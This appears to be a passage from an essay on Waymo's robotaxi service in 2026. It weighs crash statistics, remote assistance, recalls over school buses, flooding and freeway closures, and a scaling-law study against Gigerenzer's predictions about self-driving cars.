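The largest American robotaxi service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It reached 14 cities in September, when it began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

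The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported that Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week in May, and cited company data from 170 million driverless miles. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) analysed more detailed figures published by California. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles there between July and September, nearly half of them without a passenger.

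Waymo's service doesn't cover every road or every kind of weather. The company stopped using freeways in November and limits where its cars go when there is a risk of flooding. Denver's first winter of public service will show more about how well the cars drive in snow.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

The largest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They used police records and traffic data from the same areas to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. They adjusted for the streets Waymo used most and for injury crashes that people don't report. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured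 cyclists and 85% fewer that caused suspected serious injuries or deaths.

These are large differences, but all the researchers worked for Waymo and had to estimate the human figures. Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive, and the study excluded freeways. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. The company's later claim that its cars are 13 times safer for pedestrians also works out to a 92% reduction.

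Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison at this scale. If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, a fleet with the same death rate has a probability of e^(−rn) of driving n miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers.

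Averages are also a poor guide to performance in unusual conditions. The weather model FourCastNet scored well overall even when it couldn't forecast strong cyclones. Likewise, a taxi fleet can have an excellent crash record while handling one rare situation badly.

### What the service depends on

Waymo maps an area in detail before it offers rides there, so its cars don't have to work out every lane and junction as they drive. The cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Lidar still works in the dark, where a camera may struggle. Engineers also simulate dangerous or rare events. In February 2026, Waymo described a simulator that could generate scenes as unlikely as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Simulation helps prepare the cars for events that someone has thought of, and for similar ones.

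Finally, a car can send questions to remote staff, who give information or advice while the car still does the driving. Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, or about one every 206 miles and an average of 1.2 a minute. If each took one person a minute, one or two people would usually be enough. But if 500 cars needed help at once, 50 people would take ten minutes to answer them all.

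### When conditions were unusual

Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from staff. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, it said, but the requests came so close together that a backlog formed. A less reliable account, Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, adds that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually and that one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes. Waymo said it would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

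The cars could handle most of the traffic lights that had lost power by following their own rules. The remote service failed because it relied on cars needing help at different times, and the power cut made many of them need it at once.

School buses caused a longer-running problem. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, traces one fault to an August 2025 software release. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and had updated all of them by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations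 and no collisions.

On 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. According to the NTSB, the car sent staff a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, so human drivers did no better this time. But the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. Tanya Topka, head of the regulator's defects office, raised that number with the company.

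In November 2026 the regulator began to investigate whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The problem arose even though the rule about school buses was the same before and after August 2025. Waymo had changed its software, and an improvement in one part had disrupted another.

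Flooding exposed a different weakness, in how the system responded to a hazard it had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the recall.

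The most persistent failures involved closed freeway lanes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a first recall in June 2026, after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks. Waymo had suspended freeway trips in May and resumed them at the end of July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November alone. A day after three cars entered a construction zone, another briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

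California called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. It was still developing a repair when it filed another recall on 19 November. Nobody was hurt in these incidents. The reports don't include the data needed to calculate how often the cars handled closed lanes incorrectly or how often human drivers enter them by mistake. Still, a second series of incidents after the first recall suggests the original measures were inadequate.

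Waymo recalled its cars on the same day over how they respond to people directing traffic. One car followed an officer's directions, then collided with something after the officer was briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had already finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

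### More computing power and better driving

Waymo's research directly tests the claim that more computing power makes systems smarter. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 transformers, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model used five seconds of traffic to predict the movements of eight road users at once over the next 11 seconds.

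Prediction error fell toward a floor as training compute grew, following a scaling law like the one for language models. With ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and used 2.8 times as many examples, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended increasing model size and data equally for language models. For the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than a language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving requires more data because so few of the examples show uncommon situations.

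Better prediction doesn't guarantee better driving, because a car's mistakes change the situations that follow. The researchers therefore had the models drive in 30-second simulations and choose a new action every tenth of a second. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as training compute increased, again approaching a minimum.

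This result contradicts the strong claim that more computing power adds only speed, although data and model size grew along with the compute. Speed also matters, because a car must react in a fraction of a second. In a separate test, smaller models performed close to larger ones when they generated more possible paths before the program grouped them. Beyond a certain point, however, a larger model gave better results for the same amount of computation.

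The floor might reflect how unpredictable people are, but Baniodeh and colleagues also mention the limited dataset and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models. Their technical report includes no tests of conditions missing from the training data. The dataset did include roadworks, road closures and emergency vehicles, and Waymo's cars still had trouble with such situations in 2026. The study doesn't show whether larger models of this kind would have avoided those failures.

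### How the prediction has turned out

Gigerenzer has been right so far about Level 5, though four years without a Level 5 car can't show that there will never be one. Waymo's cars still need prepared maps, limits on where they go and occasional human advice, and in November they lost access to a type of road that people use every day.

His prediction about cities has been much less accurate. Waymo expanded on streets that nobody had rebuilt for it, among drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who were as unpredictable as before. After the floods and the freeway incidents, the company changed its maps and operating rules, but the roads stayed the same. California banned driverless cars from its freeways while still allowing human drivers.

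The blog performativebafflement treats the book's prediction as a claim that there will never be self-driving cars, and answers that Waymo already exists and has low crash rates. This blurs the distinction between the two levels, since Waymo's cars are Level 4. But the blog is right that the book underestimated these cars. Waymo had been offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since October 2020, well before the book came out.

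More recently, in the notes to El Podcast, the host summarises Gigerenzer's view that the likely future is Level 4 cars "plus infrastructure changes", with progress limited by the instability of the world as well as by computing power. The wording is the host's, and "infrastructure changes" could mean anything from better signs at roadworks to highways without human drivers. The more modest changes are quite plausible. For instance, a digital notice of every lane closure would give a car the same kind of help as the neighbour's warning about the crocodile.

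The service's record also suggests that the prediction failed to distinguish unpredictable events that are common from situations that are new. Nobody can know whether a particular pedestrian will step into the road, but pedestrians do so often enough for a network to learn the signs and for engineers to test its response. In Knight's terms, this is closer to risk than to uncertainty. Roadworks are harder because their layout varies by place and from night to night, and a prepared map may be wrong there. If Waymo returns to the freeways, its record in layouts that its engineers haven't seen will be better evidence on the instability claim than millions more miles on familiar streets.
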